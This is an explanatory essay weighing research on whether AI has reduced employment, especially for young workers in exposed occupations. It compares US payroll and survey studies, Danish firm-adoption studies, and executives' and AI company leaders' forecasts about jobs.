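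The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall even when fewer people have jobs. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number with jobs also fell, by 123,000. The labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), the economist Carl Weinberg calls the report "awesomely strong" and argues that most people who want a job already have one. But the rate also falls when a graduate gives up applying for office jobs and goes back to university.

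Unemployment also fell among people aged 25 and over with a degree, from 2.9% to 2.4%. This group does much of the work most exposed to AI, so the fall is good evidence against a wave of office layoffs, but the figures exclude graduates under 25. To find out whether AI has reduced hiring in particular jobs or age groups, researchers have to compare people or firms that AI affects more with those it affects less.

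### What each comparison can confuse with AI

One common method is to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Suppose employment of bookkeepers has grown by 2% since ChatGPT's release and employment of electricians by 7% (both figures are invented). Attributing the five-point difference to AI is right only if the two occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate. But people in exposed occupations tend to be better educated and better paid, and they are more likely to be able to work from home and to work in technology or finance. Anything else that has hurt such workers since late 2022 will look like an effect of AI.

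The other design compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. It measures actual use and can compare firms in the same industry, which face similar interest rates and demand. But firms choose whether to adopt. A firm that plans to shrink may buy AI to cope with fewer people, while a growing firm may have more money to try it. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that size and digital infrastructure predict adoption among Danish firms, so adopters already differed from other firms before they adopted AI.

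Comparing firms also misses effects that spread from one firm to another. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, the rival may stop hiring. AI has then reduced employment at the firm that doesn't use it, but the comparison makes adoption look good for jobs. A firm without AI may also leave jobs unfilled because its managers expect AI to do the work soon.

Both designs measure only differences between groups. If AI reduced employment by 3% in both groups, either comparison would show no effect.

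### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most influential comparison of occupations. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on ratings of how many of their tasks language models could speed up.

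They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. About half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed work, such as cleaning, manual labour and some healthcare jobs, so employment in the exposed occupations did not itself fall by 19%. A surge in hospital hiring would widen the gap even if office employment stayed the same.

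Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. Their departures became rarer in both more and less exposed occupations, and fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

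A gap this large barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The 11% fall therefore removed at most this share of all jobs:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6% over 43 months. The same change across all 164 million workers in the United States would come to about 24,000 jobs a month, less than half of the Bureau's revision for September. Young people who can't find a first office job may also take other work or stop looking, and either way they don't count as unemployed.

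These figures are still far from the scenarios with large effects. In the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4% by 2030. In the payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing in mid-2026, although these are not the same group as the scenario's cognitive occupations.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. An occupation with one standard deviation more automation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) had employment growth about 10 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. The effect shrank with age. Working through tasks with AI had no significant effect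 for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the conversations come from only one company's users.

Base pay grew at similar rates in exposed and less exposed jobs. If employers wanted fewer young workers, we might expect starting pay to fall, but wages often adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

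### How much of the gap survives the authors' own checks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

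| Adjusted for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

The adjustment for education is the hardest to interpret. Graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. If employers want fewer new graduates because the pandemic disrupted their education, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −18 and −9 points as the ends of a range. In a second sample, the adjusted estimate is −6 points and could be due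 to chance.

Some of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. AI might explain the other 17 points.

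Finally, the gap is much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, shows a difference of 2 points between 2022 and 2024 (interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs grew much faster than less exposed ones in the survey but slightly more slowly in the ADP data.

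Part of the disagreement comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Some young people may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since Census Bureau data on hiring by age and industry show a similar pattern.

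### Interest rates as a rival explanation

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue that the rate increases are more likely than AI to have caused the fall in young workers' employment. They found that job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of the year.

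They also think firms could not have replaced people so quickly. In an earlier version of the payroll study, almost half of the employment decline for software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security guarantees for companies, two months later.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring and no dismissals would shrink the 22-to-25 group by 25%, because its 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. Older groups would stay the same size, because they would gain as many people from the group below as they lost at the top.

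The same example shows how a single drop in hiring can produce a gap that widens for years. Suppose employers in the occupation hire only 22-year-olds and permanently cut hiring by 20%. After one year, there are 20% fewer 22-year-olds, so the whole group aged 22 to 25 is 5% smaller. The loss is 10% after two years, 15% after three and 20% after four, and then it stops growing. In practice, workers also join at later ages and change jobs, so the gap would probably stop widening sooner. The widening gap in mid-2026 could still partly reflect a drop in hiring in 2022 and 2023. If it keeps widening through 2027 and 2028, this explanation becomes much weaker.

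Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms in their sample cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than such ageing can explain. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger.

The other main challenge uses unemployment insurance claims. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation was claiming unemployment benefit in each month from 2015 to October 2025. In exposed occupations, that chance began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were causing growing job losses, the chance should have kept rising.

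When they didn't adjust for interest rates, Frank and colleagues also found a large increase in exposed occupations after the release. Once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, they found no significant increase left to attribute to AI. They list other possible causes, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a 2022 tax change that made employing software developers more expensive, but they don't claim to know which mattered most.

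An analysis of about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles includes people who had not yet had a job. Before ChatGPT appeared, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the jobs most exposed to AI. They were also less likely to start in highly paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

Swedish data allow a similar test, because Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers writing in ProMarket, an economics publication, studied all the job adverts on the public employment service's website and found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced the number of adverts.

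Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) respond in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. That is why adjusting for rates leaves their estimate at 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office employers.

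Frank and colleagues' adjustment has the opposite weakness. It can attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates, because rates rose in 2022 and stayed high while AI was spreading. Benefit claims are also poorly suited to testing the payroll result, because graduates who aren't hired usually can't claim benefits and the claims data don't separate young workers from older ones.

The two sides agree more about the early years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for everything that affected a firm's total employment, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom therefore seem to explain 2022 and 2023 better, while AI is a more plausible cause of the later widening. Interest rates still matter, though, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed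 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) lists them among employers' worries.

Even proof that AI has reduced employment among young workers wouldn't show whether it will transform work or settle as a useful tool. Firms that expect to need fewer people usually stop replacing departing workers before they lay anyone off, so a transformation would probably begin with less hiring. But a useful tool that takes over some junior tasks could also cause a single, lasting drop in entry-level hiring. A transformation would also affect experienced workers, and the effect hasn't spread to them so far.

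### Unemployment surveys and the occupations the government flagged

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used another source, the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate. They measured exposure partly by how much work people already do with Claude, giving automated use more weight. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's logs. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen measurably more among the exposed workers than among the comparison group.

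The survey can detect only fairly large effects. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they would notice an extra rise of about one percentage point among the exposed workers. They would therefore have seen unemployment double from 3% to 6%, as it might in a severe recession for office workers. But one point of a quarter of the labour force is:

0.01 × 0.25 × 170.5 million ≈ 430,000

So roughly 400,000 more exposed workers could be unemployed without the study being able to show it.

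They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation in a given month. Older workers saw no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant, but it comes from different data and a different measure of exposure, so it gives the payroll study some independent support. The fall in hiring needn't raise unemployment in exposed occupations, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, and many new graduates have no previous occupation. Other young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or returned to education.

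Official counts of particular occupations are easier to understand but harder to use as evidence. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that it expected AI to affect. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the healthcare boom, employment in the group fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row.

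Leaving out the occupation that grew fast makes almost any group look worse. The biggest loss was in customer service, where employment fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%. If we leave out customer service and keep medical secretaries, the group's employment grew by roughly 1.5%:

−20,000 + 130,000 = +110,000 jobs, out of about 7.3 million

The group's result therefore depends on which of two occupations a reader excludes. The figures for customer service are more informative, because it is one of the jobs where trials have found that AI saves time. But some of the other large declines probably have older causes. Since May 2022, employment has fallen by 26% among credit checkers and clerks and by 21% among radio and television announcers. Both occupations had been losing work for years to earlier software or changes in the media.

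The Bureau of Labor Statistics also picked these occupations because it expected AI to affect them, so they are not a neutral sample. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects further declines in several of them, including customer service representatives and procurement clerks. Even if employment falls as projected, that won't show that AI was the cause. Showing that would require comparing these occupations with similar ones that AI affects less.

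### Two Danish studies of firms that adopted AI

Denmark has official monthly records of pay and hours that researchers can link to surveys of AI use. Two teams used these records to compare adopters with non-adopters and got different results.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and found no effect on earnings or hours when they compared chatbot users with other workers. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, and by December 2024 both comparisons ruled out average effects above 2%. Like the American researchers, they found that employment of early-career workers had fallen in exposed occupations. But it had fallen just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, so adopting firms were not driving the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ in hiring or departures either, even when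 they also paid for company versions and trained their staff.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, uses an official survey of firms' technology to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. The researchers worked out each firm's existing employment trend from 2021 and 2022. They then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

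Employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. Large adopters stayed on trend. The small firms mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below in others, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. Wages did not change.

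| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an adopter | Workers who use chatbots, and workplaces that encourage them | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Similar workers and workplaces without this | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Work covered | 11 exposed occupations | All occupations at the firm |
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
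| Main result | No effect on earnings or hours; more than 2% ruled out | Employment 11% below its earlier path |

### What could reconcile them

The central bank's study has later data, which explains part of the difference. When Humlum and Vestergaard's records ended, the adopters in the central bank's study were only about 6% below their path, and almost half of the final gap had yet to appear. But 6% is more than 2%, so timing can't be the only reason.

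The studies also differ in whether they follow individual workers or count a firm's employees. If a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled, its existing workers may keep the same pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workers would then show no effect, while a count of the firm's employees would show a fall. But their comparison of workplaces should detect that fall, so the difference in units explains only why the results for individual workers show so little change.

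Firm size could affect the comparison of workplaces. Suppose small firms employ a fifth of all workers at adopting firms and their employment is 8% below its expected path, while large firms are on theirs (invented numbers). The average shortfall per firm could still be large, because most firms are small, but the average per worker would be only 0.2 × 8% = 1.6%, which is within Humlum and Vestergaard's limit. However, *Prompting Change*, an earlier version of the central bank study (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a similar pattern when it gave larger firms more weight, so size may not explain much of the difference.

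Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison could hide an effect on hiring, because about 40% of workers at the workplaces without chatbot policies had used chatbots at work anyway. If this private use reduced the need for new staff, hiring would fall at both kinds of workplace and the comparison would not reveal the effect. Bonin and colleagues' comparison may be cleaner because their non-adopters say that the firm doesn't use AI, although employees there may also use chatbots privately.

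The second study could instead show an effect where there is none, because it projects each firm's earlier growth into the future. In an invented example, a firm grew by 5% a year during the recovery from the pandemic, then slowed to a normal 1% for three years without any help from AI. It ends up below its projected path by:

1 − (1.01 / 1.05)³ ≈ 11%

A rival that grew by 1% a year throughout would be exactly on its trend. If fast-growing firms were more likely to try AI in 2023, the study would find an 11% gap even if AI had no effect on jobs, and that gap would widen steadily, as the real one did. Bonin and colleagues report that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost equally well before 2023, but they fitted the trends to data from those same years.

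The drop in hiring was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, which is better evidence that AI mattered, since a general slowdown should have affected jobs across the firm more equally. It isn't conclusive, because a small firm that hired many office staff in 2021 might have hired fewer later anyway. About half of the firms that adopted AI said it had not yet been profitable. This makes it less likely that AI had already replaced many workers, though firms may cut hiring before they see a profit.

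Bonin and colleagues think a firm's use of AI and its employment are probably both part of a wider strategy, so they don't claim that AI caused the gap. Differences between firms could also explain Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of no effect. Firms with good prospects may be more inclined to encourage chatbot use, and their growth could offset jobs lost to AI.

Other studies of firms are inconclusive. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues tried to separate AI's effect from firms' own decisions to adopt it by predicting AI use at European firms from adoption at similar US firms. Across more than 12,000 firms, they found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% with no loss of jobs. The method works only if whatever drives adoption at the US firms doesn't affect European employment in some other way. Chen and Stratton also found no significant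 change in staff numbers at software firms. By contrast, Frank and colleagues cite a US study in which junior employment at firms that advertised jobs working with generative AI fell relative to other firms from 2023. In the same data, junior employment had begun to lag behind senior employment by mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Even if AI caused the whole 11% gap, it would have had little effect on Denmark's total employment so far, because the firms that shrank employ too few people. Exposed industries lost jobs relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that to firms adopting AI. But the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. If the newer adopters follow the same path as the 2023 adopters, their employment should be clearly below trend by 2027 or 2028, and the national figures would reflect almost three times as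 many adopting firms.

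## Judging executives' forecasts and layoff announcements

News stories often fail to distinguish between two kinds of executive forecast about AI and jobs. The heads of AI companies forecast what AI will do to the whole economy. They see new models before almost anyone else, but have no special knowledge of how hospitals or insurers decide whom to hire. Ordinary executives forecast what AI will do at their own firms, where they make the hiring decisions, but few of them know what AI will be able to do in three years. The best-known forecast from the head of an AI company is many times larger than ordinary executives expect.

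### What Amodei and Altman have said since 2025

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass with very low pay or no work.

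In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. But a firm whose 100 employees each produce ten times as much needs all of them only if it can sell ten times as much. He also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption", a caveat Lichtenberg (2026) stresses in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

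Three weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, but added that the harm to jobs "still may" happen. He gave no job figures. His main example was his own messages, which he had let AI answer before going back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person. That may hold for a chief executive's messages, but it doesn't extend to work such as processing invoices, where few people care who does it.

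In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that both men were admitting they had been wrong. That is a fair summary of Altman's remarks but not of Amodei's. The story also says Amodei's original forecast covered half of white-collar jobs, when it covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Leaving out "entry-level" makes the forecast several times larger. Checking the original wording before judging a forecast helps avoid such errors.

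Amodei was gloomier in his next statement, the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there is "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, and that this may be "an intrinsic property of the ...". In October, Altman told Stanford business students that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but more slowly than many expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

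These later statements give no new unemployment rate, so the forecast from May 2025 is still the one to score. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Amodei was warning AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. "Some" is much weaker than "half", and five years from November 2026 ends in late 2031. If readers reset the deadline with every interview, they will never find the forecast wrong.

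### What Anthropic's economists say

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on why AI had not visibly changed the US labour market. According to Lichtenberg's summary, unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and newer data confirmed McCrory's earlier finding with Massenkoff that unemployment had not risen more among workers exposed to AI.

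McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. People who know a subject well also get better results from AI. This explains why occupations haven't disappeared, but a firm can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. If AI does half the work of ten invoice clerks, five clerks can do the rest.

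McCrory was describing mid-2026 and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so both could be right, although Lichtenberg's headline says McCrory explained why Amodei was wrong. McCrory's one forecast was that unemployment wouldn't be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". That will be hard to score in July 2027 unless someone first decides what counts as noticeable and how to identify AI's part in any rise.

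The scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026 show what would have to happen for Amodei's forecast to come true. Unemployment passes 10% only in the extreme scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and fast adoption. Employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5%, or about 22 million jobs, but even then unemployment is just under 12% in 2030, near the bottom of Amodei's range and at the very end of the period his forecast covers.

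In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI. About 2.5% of today's 164 million workers, or 4.1 million people, have to leave knowledge work. By 2030, 3.0 million of them have moved to other occupations and 1.1 million are still looking for a new one. Unemployment therefore rises only to 4.6%, because it doesn't count the people who have already moved.

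The model leaves out recessions, government responses and highly capable robots. Some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Anthropic also asked nearly 11,000 Americans in August what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the typical answers as inputs, the model projects unemployment of about 5% in 2030. About one respondent in ten held views that lead to the extreme scenario. The survey didn't ask people to forecast unemployment, so the 5% is the model's calculation.

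### What ordinary executives expect at their own firms

The best evidence on ordinary executives comes from the four-country survey described in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered the same questions. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The US and British survey teams recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and don't pay them, which helps keep out the impostors common in paid online surveys.

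| | Firms using AI | AI's effect on employment, past three years | Expected effect on employment, next three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.1% | −1.2% | +2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | −0.1% | −1.4% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.1% | Smaller than in the US or Britain | +0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | +0.3% | Smaller than in the US or Britain | +0.9% |
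| All firms | 69% | About zero | −0.7% | +1.4% |

Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and almost as many said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee. About 60% expected no effect on either over the next three years. The average for all firms weights each country by its number of responses, so Germany counts for more than the much larger United States. The forecast change in employment for US firms is −1.2%, compared with the better-known −0.7% for all firms.

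The employment figure depends on how the researchers coded the answers. Executives chose from five options, and the researchers counted any expected cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. Only 8% of executives chose that option, but they account for more than half of all the expected cuts:

small cuts: 0.18 × 2.5% = 0.45%

large cuts: 0.08 × 7.5% = 0.60%

Firms that expect to grow because of AI bring the overall expected fall in jobs down to 0.7%. If the firms expecting large cuts plan to lose 20% of their staff, the average fall is about 1.7%. The coding also caps the result, so the survey measures small effects well but would badly understate a transformation. If every executive expected AI to eliminate half of the jobs at their firm, the survey would still show a fall of only 7.5%.

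Yotzov and colleagues compared tens of thousands of past forecasts by executives with what happened at the same firms a year later. When executives at one firm expected employment to grow 10 percentage points faster than executives at another did, employment at the first firm grew about 5 points faster on average. The forecasts contain information but exaggerate the differences between firms. This record is a fairly weak reason for confidence in executives' AI forecasts, although Yotzov and colleagues cite it as one. The past forecasts covered total employment over one year, while the AI forecasts cover only AI's effect on employment over three years.

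Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected a reduction of 1.4%. They foresaw the largest cuts in wholesale and retail (2.0%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%), whereas Amodei was warning about office jobs. The survey's definition of AI includes robots and self-driving vehicles, so some executives may have been thinking of warehouse automation.

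Yotzov and colleagues also asked roughly 3,000 US employees about their own employers. On average, the employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9% over three years. US executives expected employment to fall by 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 points. Executives probably know more about hiring plans, while employees may know more about which tasks AI does badly. Neither group was asked to forecast jobs at firms that don't exist yet, or jobs that appear elsewhere when AI makes people richer.

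### The forecasts in numbers of people

The forecasts are easier to compare when converted into numbers of people. The US has about 164 million workers and a labour force of 170.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At 4.0% unemployment, about 6.8 million people are out of work. At 10%, the number would be 17.1 million, or 10.2 million more.

| Forecast or scenario for the US | By | What it implies |
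|---|---|---|
| Employees, about their own employers | Late 2028 | 0.8 million more jobs |
| Executives, about their own firms | Late 2028 | 2.0 million fewer jobs |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | 2030 | 1.0 million more unemployed |
| Amodei, 10% unemployment | May 2030 | 10.2 million more unemployed |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 2030 | 13.5 million more unemployed |
| Amodei, 20% unemployment | May 2030 | 27.3 million more unemployed |

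Amodei's range is about 5 to 14 times what US executives expect, partly because it covers a longer period. Spread over five years, his forecast is 2.0 to 5.5 million people a year, still three to eight times the executives' 0.7 million. The real gap is probably larger, because many people who lose a job find another and don't stay unemployed. The executives' figure is also slightly too high, since it applies their answers to government workers and the self-employed.

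### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month over 42 months. US employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so AI was the stated cause of about 0.3% of layoffs. Even if all 208,000 had happened in the last twelve months, the share would be about 1%.

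US executives in the four-country survey similarly reported that AI had reduced employment by 0.09% over three years, which would be about 150,000 jobs nationwide. The two figures measure different things, since the survey subtracts jobs that AI added, and both rely on companies to say what AI caused.

A company may have several reasons to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. A firm that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. Companies may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but hasn't taken over anyone's tasks. Rogelberg reports that Meta and Amazon, which are both spending heavily on data centres, were among the technology firms that cited AI as a driver of cuts in 2026. Announced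 cuts can also exceed the layoffs that follow. For example, a Claims Journal headline about a unit of the insurer Allianz gave the figure as "up to 1,800" jobs, which is a maximum.

Other companies have reasons not to mention AI. Blaming it can anger staff, customers and politicians, so a firm may call AI-related cuts a restructuring. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with AI, the call-centre company may attribute its layoffs to a lost contract. A firm that loses customers to a rival with better AI will probably blame weak demand.

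The biggest omission from layoff announcements is reduced hiring, because firms don't announce the jobs they decide not to fill. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment, and they expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If the same split held for past cuts in the US, 208,000 layoffs would go with about 416,000 jobs that firms didn't fill. The total of 624,000 would still be 0.4% of US employment.

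Estimates based on trends are larger. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth in those jobs from 2005 to 2019 had continued (report described in *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that firms never hired these workers: "The missing workers aren't being laid off."

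This figure includes the effects of everything that slowed office hiring, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. It is also sensitive to the assumed trend. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected 33.4 million jobs, so growth just 0.7 percentage points a year below the trend since 2019 would account for all of it. The true number of jobs lost to AI could lie anywhere between Goldman's count and this one, or below Goldman's if companies have exaggerated AI's role.

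### Talk of AI on earnings calls

According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors on earnings calls, even though its effects aren't clear in national data.

Such references can multiply without any change in productivity. Suppose 100 firms report a productivity gain every year, and five of them credit AI in 2023 but forty do in 2026. References to AI have risen eightfold, but the number of firms with gains hasn't changed. Some of the forty may have switched from crediting new software or better management. Executives on these calls are also speaking to potential investors. In the central banks' surveys, which were not addressed to investors, about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity.

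Earnings calls would be more useful if researchers checked executives' claims about AI against their firms' later financial accounts. If firms that credit AI this year have faster growth in sales per employee next year than similar firms that don't, the claims are informative. A rising number of AI mentions is about equally likely whether AI transforms work or stays a useful tool, because executives would discuss it in either case.

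### How to score a forecast, with Amodei's as the example

A reader can score a forecast only if it gives an exact quantity and a deadline, and should also know how often such an event happens anyway. The forecaster's interests and past record help the reader decide how much weight to give the forecast.

The unemployment part of Amodei's forecast has a clear measure, the official rate, and a clear deadline. The part about entry-level white-collar jobs lacks a clear measure because those jobs have no official definition. One workable substitute is employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, these workers were at most about 6% of the total, or 9.3 million people nationally, so half of them would be at most about 4.7 million.

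Under this definition, the two parts of the forecast don't match. If all 4.7 million became unemployed and nobody else did, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to about 6.7%. Reaching 10% would require another 5.5 million people to lose work, so either many older workers would have to lose their jobs too or Amodei meant a much broader group. The employment gap between these young workers and their less exposed peers widened by four points in eleven months, to 19% in June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is well short of half even if AI caused the entire gap.

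The official monthly unemployment rate, which goes back to 1948, has reached 10% in three periods: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Three times in 79 years gives a chance of roughly 13% for the three and a half years that remain:

3 / 79 × 3.5 ≈ 0.13

That is the chance from any cause, and none of the three cases had anything to do with AI. If a financial crash pushed unemployment to 10% in 2029, Amodei would not have been right about AI. For his explanation to hold, unemployment would have to rise much more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The monthly unemployment rate has never reached 20%.

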